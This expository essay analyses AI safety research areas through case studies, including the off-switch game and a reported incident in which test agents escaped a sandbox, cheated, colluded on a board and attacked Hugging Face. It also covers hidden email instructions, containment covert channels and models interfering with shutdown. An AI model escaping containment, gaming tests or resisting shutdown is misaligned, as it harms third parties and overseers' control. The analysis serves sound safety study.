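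Adding a second filter helps less than it seems to, because filters can fail together, as the two obstacle detectors can in heavy snow. A filter built from a language model may share the weaknesses of the model it protects, and an adaptive attacker will look for inputs that pass both.

A defence's success rate against a fixed list of attacks measures only how well it handles known attacks, so anyone who proposes a defence should also try hard to break it. Their attempts set only a lower limit on what attackers can do, since the next team may try harder or think of something new.

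### Randomised smoothing

One way to end this contest is to build a defence that no attack within stated limits can beat. Verifiers can guarantee this for individual images, but they must analyse the network's internal calculations, which takes much more computation as networks grow. *Randomised smoothing* uses only the network's outputs, so it works for much larger classifiers.

Take any classifier f and an input x, such as an image in the form of a list of numbers. Add random noise to every number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and record the label that f gives. Repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier gives x the label that came up most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy of x. If p is more than one half, no altered input within a distance

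R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x can change the smoothed classifier's label. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the distribution below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof depends on how the attacker can move the noisy copies of x, which form a cloud around it. 90% of the cloud lies in the region where f gives the original label. Altering x moves the whole cloud by the same distance without changing its shape, and the attacker wants to move as much of it as possible out of that region.

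For a given p, the attacker loses most of the cloud from the region when the boundary is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. In that case the boundary is 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x. After a move of distance d, the share of the cloud still inside is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This is 75% for d = 0.3 and falls to 50% only at d = 0.64. A boundary of any other shape leaves at least as much inside, so the original label keeps its majority at every distance below R, regardless of how f works or how clever the attacker is.

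Among other gaps, the guarantee does not cover changes larger than R. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly can change each number by only 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step scale. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every colour value there by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 43, almost 70 times R. The proof does not cover stickers of that size, which are the more practical attack on a road sign.

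Engineers also have to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate can be wrong with some small probability. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is 1.91. Even in the best case, then, a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by about 55%.

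The theorem guarantees that the label stays the same, but that label may be wrong. More noise increases R for a given p, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. If no label has a clear majority, the theorem provides no certificate.

The method suits images better than language. Swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a hidden instruction may be a whole new paragraph, so attacks on text cannot be defined by a small distance from the original input. Some researchers have adapted the idea by making several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the answers. This takes several times as much computation and may make the final answer worse.

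### Limiting what a deceived model can do

No current defence stops every hidden instruction, so designers can assume that some will succeed and build the system to limit the damage. Vassilev and colleagues suggest giving several models different permissions, or letting a model deal with untrustworthy sources only through a narrow interface.

Consider an assistant that reads a user's email and can pay bills. In the simplest design, one model reads everything and can make any payment, so a hidden instruction in one email could empty the account. A safer design divides the work:

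- The first model sees the user's request and can propose a payment, but never reads an email.
- The second model reads the emails but cannot use any tools. It can pass on only an amount and the name of a supplier.
- An ordinary program checks that the supplier is on a list the user has approved and that the amount is under a limit. It then makes the payment.

A hidden instruction can still deceive the second model, but it can no longer make the system send money to a stranger. Engineers can verify this from the program and the list, without knowing anything about either model. In terms of φ and ψ, the designers have dropped the assumption that the model resists manipulation, which they could not support, and chosen a requirement that does not need it. The supervisor of the robot in the nuclear store relies on the same idea.

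The protection covers only the actions the program checks. A fraudulent email could still make the user overpay an approved supplier, up to the payment limit. If the user asks for a summary, a hidden instruction can make the summary false, and no payment limit will prevent that.

The main drawback of this design is that it makes the system less useful. "Do whatever my landlord's email asks" is a sensible request to a human assistant, but the system has to refuse it because it must not obey instructions found in the email. The user must also approve each new supplier, and may stop reading the approval requests if they become frequent.

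In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much a more general design of this type, called CaMeL, reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, another reads untrusted content without access to tools, and a conventional program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. On AgentDojo, a set of office-type tasks for testing agents against hidden instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

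A loss of seven percentage points seems modest in exchange for a guarantee. The loss is probably larger for open-ended work, such as web research, where an agent cannot plan its next step until it has read the previous page. Designers must also write the rules about which data may go where. If a rule is too loose or too strict, that is a validation failure, which the guarantee does not cover.

### Containing the system itself

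Permission limits restrict a system even when nobody has deceived it. *Containment*, which means running a system in a restricted environment, has the same aim, and Russell and colleagues recommend it in their discussion of long-term security. If no container suits every system, they suggest designing each system and its container together, so that knowledge of one can inform the design of the other.

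*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists what a good container needs. It should have no vulnerabilities of its own, preferably with a proof, and be hard to disable by accident. Developers must also want to use it, so it must run the same experiments at nearly the same speed with familiar tools. A secure container that slows research by half will tempt teams in a hurry to work outside it. The survey therefore proposes attracting developers with better tools for inspecting the system than they would otherwise have.

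Perfect isolation would make the system useless, because people run it to get something out. Even a container that allows only "yes" and "no" answers lets out information, since 20 such answers can specify any one of about a million messages. The survey also warns about less obvious channels, such as a system that might hide part of its activity by putting special characters in its log files, or affect nearby equipment through the electrical behaviour of its hardware.

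Good behaviour inside a container may not continue outside it. A capable system with harmful goals would have a reason to appear harmless until people trusted it enough to release it. Containment limits what a system can do, but it provides little evidence about whether releasing the system would be wise. The survey therefore describes the ability to inspect a system's beliefs and goals as perhaps more important than containment.

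Using "security" to cover threats from both outsiders and the system itself fits the 2015 definition poorly, but the two threats call for much of the same engineering and reasoning. Restricted permissions, isolation and monitoring work against both, and a system that searches persistently for a way around a restriction will find rare weaknesses just as a human attacker would. When an outsider's hidden instruction takes over an agent, the harmful action comes from both the outsider and the system, and a program can block an action such as a payment without determining which of them is responsible.

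But the differences between an outside attacker and an AI agent matter when someone has to judge the evidence. An outsider has to gain access, whereas an agent may already have passwords, tools and the company's source code because its work requires them. Developers can also retrain their own system or switch it off, but they can't do this to an outside attacker. A test in which hired experts fail to break in from outside provides almost no evidence about whether an agent could get out. In 2026, an OpenAI model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox without any outside attacker directing it.

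Writing about safety and security in general, Zhao similarly argues that people must be able to name two risks separately before they can analyse how they interact. Classified by the direction of harm, a system that escapes its container is a safety problem, though engineers may use security methods to prevent it. The clearest usage is to keep "security" for the 2015 definition and say "containment" for defence against a system's own unwanted actions. A claim that an agent is "secure" should then state which attackers it covers, and a separate claim should state what the agent could do if it tried to escape.

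## Keeping human control of a system in operation

Permission limits and containers restrict what a system can do, but it can still do the wrong thing within those limits, and then a person has to step in. In 2015, Russell and colleagues called this ability to step in *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, and listed how to define it among the open research questions.

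### From weapons to two general conditions

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists three common objections to such weapons. The weapons may be unable to tell civilians from soldiers or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Leaving a decision about killing to a machine may be wrong in principle, however good the machine is. And when an attack kills the wrong people, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

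The campaign group Article 36 condensed these concerns into the principle that humans should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, the relevant decisions about the use of force. The principle attracted wide agreement but gave little guidance on what engineers should build or lawmakers should require. For example, a person whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on is present for every decision but has hardly any control over what happens.

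Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, which they adapt from a philosophical theory about when people are responsible for their own actions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

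Tracking depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. One image classifier correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in most of the photographs it received, but its answers depended on whether there was snow in the background, not on the animal. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing allows responsibility to rest on an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody could stop after launch, if she understood what it would do.

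Neither condition makes a system good. Suppose a commander, seeking a military advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. On this account, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what she wants and she is clearly responsible.

The conditions also don't require anyone to approve each attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on it, while the legal scholar Roorda thinks following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control in advance. But they doubt that commanders currently understand these weapons well enough to do so, since a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether an enemy could tamper with the software.

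### A supervisor with 300 alerts an hour

A bank employee might supervise a fraud detector that flags accounts a thief may control and needs her approval to freeze each one. If it sends her 300 alerts an hour, she has 12 seconds for each. A proper check takes two minutes, so she could check only 30 alerts an hour, or one in ten, even if she approved the rest instantly. If 2% of the alerts are wrong, she receives six wrong ones an hour. By checking 30 alerts at random each hour, she will catch one wrong alert every 100 minutes on average and approve about nine other wrong ones in that time.

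The bank wants to freeze an account only if a thief controls it. Tracking therefore requires that the account would have stayed open if there had been no thief. She stops only a tenth of the freezes that wrong alerts would cause, so tracking otherwise depends on the software not raising those alerts. If the software has learned to flag every foreign purchase, much as the classifier learned to look for snow, it will flag customers on holiday, and she will usually approve freezing their accounts.

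Tracing requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, so it fails when those are different people. Suppose an operator knows that customers will blame her, but doesn't know how the software works or how often it is wrong. The developers know both, but they assume that she will catch the mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who understand a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate the weapon.

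The bank could fix this without hiring more supervisors. A manager could measure the error rate, raise the detector's threshold until it sends only 30 alerts an hour, and take responsibility for the fraud it then misses. The supervisor would make a tenth as many decisions and have much more control over each.

However, a system can meet both conditions before it starts and still be impossible to stop afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, but a check before launch can count as prevention. Russell and colleagues' question about control, "can I fix it?", also requires that somebody can intervene while the system is running.

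### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's place in a system's decisions with three phrases:

- A person is *in the loop* if the system waits for approval before it acts.
- A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene.
- A person is *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

In practice, the first two differ in what happens when the supervisor is slow to respond. The action waits if the supervisor is in the loop, but goes ahead if they are only on the loop. Waiting is usually safer for a bank transfer, but an emergency brake would be useless if it had to wait for approval.

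These phrases can mislead when the system is fast. The driver of the car with the emergency brake can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, so she is nominally on the loop. But the brakes engage fully within 0.3 seconds, and she will probably need longer than that to realise that the "lorry" ahead is an overhead sign, so she is out of the loop for the first moments of a false alarm.

Aircraft have a similar problem. Pilots normally defer to the collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, although they can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the pilot's responsibility then rests largely on checking beforehand that the system will allow the right response. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

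### The time an intervention takes

To intervene, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Each step takes time. The table shows assumed times, for illustration, for a driver who has to take over from an automated car at 120 km/h (33 metres per second).

| Step | What the driver does | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the warning and looks up | 1 s | 33 m |
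| Understanding | Works out what is ahead and which lanes are free | 3 s | 100 m |
| Deciding | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | 1 s | 33 m |
| Acting | Moves hands and feet to the controls | 1 s | 33 m |
| Total | | 6 s | 200 m |

Experiments in driving simulators typically find that drivers need a few seconds to take over after a warning, and longer if they were absorbed in something else. These figures depend on what the experimenters time, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

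The car also needs distance to brake, 79 metres from 120 km/h at a deceleration of 7 m/s². If its sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead and it warns the driver immediately, she has 121 metres, or 3.6 seconds, left for all four steps. A driver who needs six seconds could stop in time only if the sensors detected the lorry about 280 metres away.

Every step also has to succeed. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the intervention succeeds only 66% of the time. Improving one step may not help if another is the bottleneck. A louder alarm would not help the bank employee, who already notices every alert but has no time to understand it.

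Designers can sometimes give people more time to decide by having the system pause. The monitor that OpenAI added after its long-running model broke the rules can halt the work when a sequence of actions looks suspicious. This puts a person in the loop for the suspicious cases and on the loop for the rest. The arrangement is good when a pause does little harm, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop in its lane.

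### Why people stop checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly, or despite evidence that it is wrong. It removes much of the value of a second opinion. Suppose software detects 90% of tumours on scans, and a radiologist working alone detects 80%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 2% of tumours. But if she looks only where the software has placed a mark, they miss at least 10%, because she cannot find a tumour that the software missed. She may still reject some false alarms.

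*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that point in this direction. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when software helped them find polyps (growths in the bowel). This is only indirect evidence, because searching more efficiently might also reduce eye movement. More worryingly, doctors in the other experiment became significantly worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected support from software.

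Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who are used to such software perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether a patient had a colonoscopy with AI or without. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

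The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that three months was long enough for them to forget how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI.

But the design cannot show that AI caused the fall. After Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, though the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

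A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

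| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The Polish rate for colonoscopies with AI, measured in the same months as the 22.4%, was also lower than the rate before AI. Chance could explain that difference, but one would also expect it if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. Deskilling alone would not obviously explain it, since the doctors had the software's help.

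The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling either. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that considers both results, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems right. Anyone who relies on a person as the backup for an AI system should measure how well that person performs without it.

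### Green's critique of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the law and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do this effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. He concludes that the policies can make matters worse, because they legitimise faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

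Suppose a city can buy an algorithm that makes mistakes in 2% of cases or a cheaper one that makes them in 5%. The cheaper one would be hard to defend by itself. But the city expects an official to catch nine in ten mistakes, which would leave mistakes in only 0.5% of cases, so it buys the cheaper one. If the official catches only three in ten, 3.5% remain, and the city would have done better to buy the more accurate algorithm and have no official. When a mistake comes to light, the city and the vendor can also blame the official.

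Green later said that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). This is a practical reason why the official might miss so many, and the bank employee has the same problem.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a constructive reply. It accepts that some oversight is ineffective, and sets out four conditions for oversight that works. The bank employee shows what each involves:

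- *Causal power*: she can refuse an alert and keep the account open.
- *Epistemic access*: she has enough information, and enough time to use it, to tell a wrong alert from a right one.
- *Self-control*: she isn't too tired or distracted to act on what she knows.
- *Fitting intentions*: she is trying to prevent harm. A bonus for clearing the queue quickly would undermine this.

At 300 alerts an hour, she meets the first condition but not the second. The conditions are useful because they show what the bank should change, whereas she would satisfy a rule that requires only "human oversight."

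This reply is compatible with much of Green's proposal. Green (2021) would make agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. He objects to oversight that people take on trust, not to all human judgement.

His demand for evidence is also practical, because the bank could plant alerts it knows to be wrong and count how many the supervisor refuses. If she refuses all of 30 planted alerts, then by the 3/n rule the bank can be 95% confident that she misses less than about 10% of such alerts. This works only if the planted alerts look like real ones. Otherwise she might recognise them, much as models recognise tests.

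### Why a goal can conflict with an off switch

The fraud detector does nothing to stop its supervisor from refusing an alert, but a system that plans how to achieve a goal may resist human control if that helps it achieve the goal. Suppose a robot scores 10 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and it always succeeds unless someone switches it off on the way, which happens 10% of the time. Its expected score is 9 if it leaves its off switch alone. Disabling the switch, if it can do that without losing points, raises the expected score to 10, so a robot that maximises its expected score will disable it.

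An AI system can resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008, and Russell later put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others have replied that an AI system would have no reason to resist unless someone explicitly gave it one. The example shows why this is wrong for a system that maximises a fixed score and can reach its own switch, though not every AI system is like that.

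*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out requirements for a system that its programmers can correct. The system should tolerate, and preferably assist, their attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

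One approach is to give the robot points for being switched off, but the number has to be exactly right. If shutdown is worth 8 points, the robot will still disable its switch, because coffee is worth 10. If shutdown is worth 12, it will switch itself off as soon as it can. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so it has no reason to disable its switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says that indifference is the best that Soares and his co-authors could achieve with this kind of approach.

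A robot that people often interrupt might also learn to avoid the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods can still learn the behaviour that would be best for the original task if nobody interrupted them, provided interruptions are not too frequent.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, tried to give the robot a positive reason to keep its switch. Their robot wants whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

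- It can *act* immediately, which bypasses the person.
- It can *switch itself off*, which is worth 0.
- It can *defer*, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

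Switching itself off is better, at 0. But if the person knows the value of the action and never makes mistakes, deferring is better still. She allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −20, so deferring yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore has an incentive of 6 to keep its switch working. Whatever the numbers are, deferring to a perfectly informed and rational person is at least as good as the alternatives, because that person never makes the outcome worse. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

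The robot defers because the human's decision carries information. If a random event such as lightning might switch it off instead, waiting would never be better than the better of its other two options.

Human error changes the result. Suppose the probability that the action is good rises to 0.9, but the person makes the wrong decision one time in five. Acting now yields 9 − 2 = 7. If the robot defers, she allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so deferring yields

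0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8

The robot does better by bypassing her. With the original probability of 0.6, it would still have deferred, because deferring to the same person would yield 3.2 and its best alternative is 0. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
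|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, using the same kind of formula as for the householder's choice between morning and evening cleaning. If a person wrongly stops a +10 action one time in five, this formula implies that she wrongly allows a −20 action only one time in 17. Deferring then yields 7.08, slightly more than acting. The robot's decision can therefore depend on a fairly small detail in its model of human error.

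They also derive a general formula. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action. E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises as the action becomes more valuable, and it roughly measures how well her decisions reflect what is good for her. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her information, and the second is what it would lose if her interventions were random.

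### Objections to the game

Although the formula suggests making the robot very uncertain, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The right amount of uncertainty shrinks as the robot learns. After years of observing the person, the robot might move from the first row of the table to the last, where it would bypass anyone who makes a mistake more than 2% of the time.

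Another objection is that the game makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. In the example with a probability of 0.9 and a person who errs one time in five, deferring is worth 6.8. If the robot could find out the action's true value by itself, it could expect 9, so it would have a strong incentive to disable the switch first, in case she wrongly stopped it.

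I think the most serious problem is that the robot's beliefs may be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the assumption about beliefs explicit by having chance draw the action's value from a probability distribution that both players know. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also assumes shared knowledge of this kind, but concedes that it is unlikely in real applications.

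Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.99, and the person makes a mistake one time in 20. The robot expects 9.7 from acting and about 9.4 from deferring, so it acts. The true expected value of acting is −2, and that of deferring is 5.3. The robot bypasses the person because it is badly mistaken, which is when she most needs the switch. In the verification formula, the accuracy of the robot's beliefs has become part of φ.

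The 2025 analysis does support the central idea under weaker assumptions. It considers several models of imperfectly rational people, including people who cannot rank every pair of outcomes, and finds that a robot will defer to such a person only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, since the robot that acts at a probability of 0.9 is uncertain but does not defer. The analysis warns against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

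It is also unclear how far the game applies to current language models. Their developers don't give them an explicit probability distribution over what people want, and training may produce behaviour that no simple utility function describes. In recent tests, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. But the results varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions. Until developers can explain that variation, an off switch should work without the model's cooperation, which requires containing the model so that it can't access the switch.

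## Whether the four questions separate failures cleanly

Control already depends on security when an off switch relies on containment. Russell and colleagues introduce their four headings by saying that different ways an AI system can fail correspond to different areas of research. If the correspondence is clean, each failure should belong under one heading, and answering that heading's question should prevent it. Three cases can test whether this holds: a fatal crash, a constructed attack on an email assistant, and an intrusion by AI agents during a test.

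### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

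| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It classifies her as a vehicle again, then switches several times between the two |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
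| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road, and predicted that she would stand still or follow a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

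The one-second delay was also part of the design. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software first waited for the hazard to be confirmed or for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car covered about 19 metres during it. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact. The design left hard braking to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

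Validation failed first. The car recorded no sensor or system failures, and the software seems to have followed its design throughout, but the design included a false assumption about where people cross, which testing had not exposed. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, a total of about 560,000 miles, which is less than 1% of the distance Americans drive per road death.

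Correcting the assumption would probably have prevented the crash. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

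But other changes would probably have been enough too. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car also came with Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated that system with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors and no response from the driver. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

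The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, which makes the crash a failure of control. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, starts instead with the software's misclassifications and treats weak oversight as having made them worse. Both readings fit the facts. The failure of control also rested on the false assumption that the operator would be watching. She was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had a camera pointed at her and could have tested the assumption, but it rarely reviewed the recordings.

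The discarded tracking record is also hard to classify because engineers write requirements at several levels. If a programmer was told to discard the record whenever the classification changed, and did so, the tracker met its specification but not the broader requirement that the car avoid people. The same mistake can then be a validation failure to the programmer and a verification failure to someone who checks the tracker's specification against that broader requirement.

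### The email assistant

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. A stranger emails the user and hides a line in the message telling the assistant to forward the user's last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant does so. An unauthorised party has deliberately manipulated the system, so this is a security failure by the 2015 definition.

It is also a failure of verification or validation, depending on what the designers claimed. Suppose ψ is that the assistant sends a document only when the user has asked for it:

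- If φ is that every instruction in the assistant's input comes from the user, the stranger's message makes φ false. Any proof that φ implies ψ still stands, and validation has failed.
- If φ allows emails with any content at all, φ is true and ψ is false, so verification has failed.

The assistant does exactly the same thing in both versions.

An assistant can make the same mistake, for the same reason, without an attacker. A colleague asks the user to comment on a draft letter to suppliers, which contains the sentence "Please forward your last ten invoices to this address." The assistant forwards the user's invoices. This is not a security failure, because nobody meant to manipulate the assistant. Whether a failure counts as a security failure therefore depends partly on the intentions of someone outside the system.

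Better security would still have depended on verification and validation. An ordinary program could restrict the assistant to a list of addresses the user has approved, much like the list of approved suppliers for the assistant that pays bills. Engineers would then have to verify the program, and someone would have to validate the list, which might include a supplier whose account a thief controls. Control comes too late here, because switching the assistant off when the user finds the forwarded invoices the next morning won't get them back.

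### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

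The trouble began with tasks that nobody could complete. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that on 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended this. The July test had a similar problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

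This is a validation failure, because the test rewarded an answer and gave agents no good way to stop without one. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed OpenAI's scoring would check how they had found it. The extra effort could not have raised their scores.

The other three questions come in as well:

- *Verification*: OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about.
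- *Security*: Hugging Face suffered an ordinary security failure, since unauthorised parties entered its systems. For OpenAI, the agents were its own and were running where it had put them, so the failure was one of containment.
- *Control*: an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised activity in late May, and a monitoring tool flagged more on 27 June, but the run continued until an internal service failed on 4 July. OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on the July test. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left its deployment safeguards off deliberately, to measure what the models could do.

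Removing the impossible tasks would have helped, but probably not enough, because OpenAI found that agents had also cheated on other tasks and that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. Better control looks more promising, since OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it had learned from this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic. An alert also doesn't help if the run continues, as it did in June. There is little outside evidence on the early warnings because METR (2026) mostly investigated 7 to 13 July.

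### Why the overlap is unavoidable

The formula φ ⇒ ψ explains why these failures fall under more than one heading. When a system does something people don't want, verification failed if φ was true and ψ was false, and validation failed in every other case. Verification and validation therefore cover every failure between them. For example, an attacker who replaces the software makes φ false if φ includes the assumption that the verified program is the one running, so the attack counts as a validation failure.

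Security and control cannot add failures that verification and validation miss. Security failures are the ones among these that somebody caused on purpose. Control concerns what people can do about a failure under any heading once it has begun, so its question, "can I fix it?", assumes an earlier failure.

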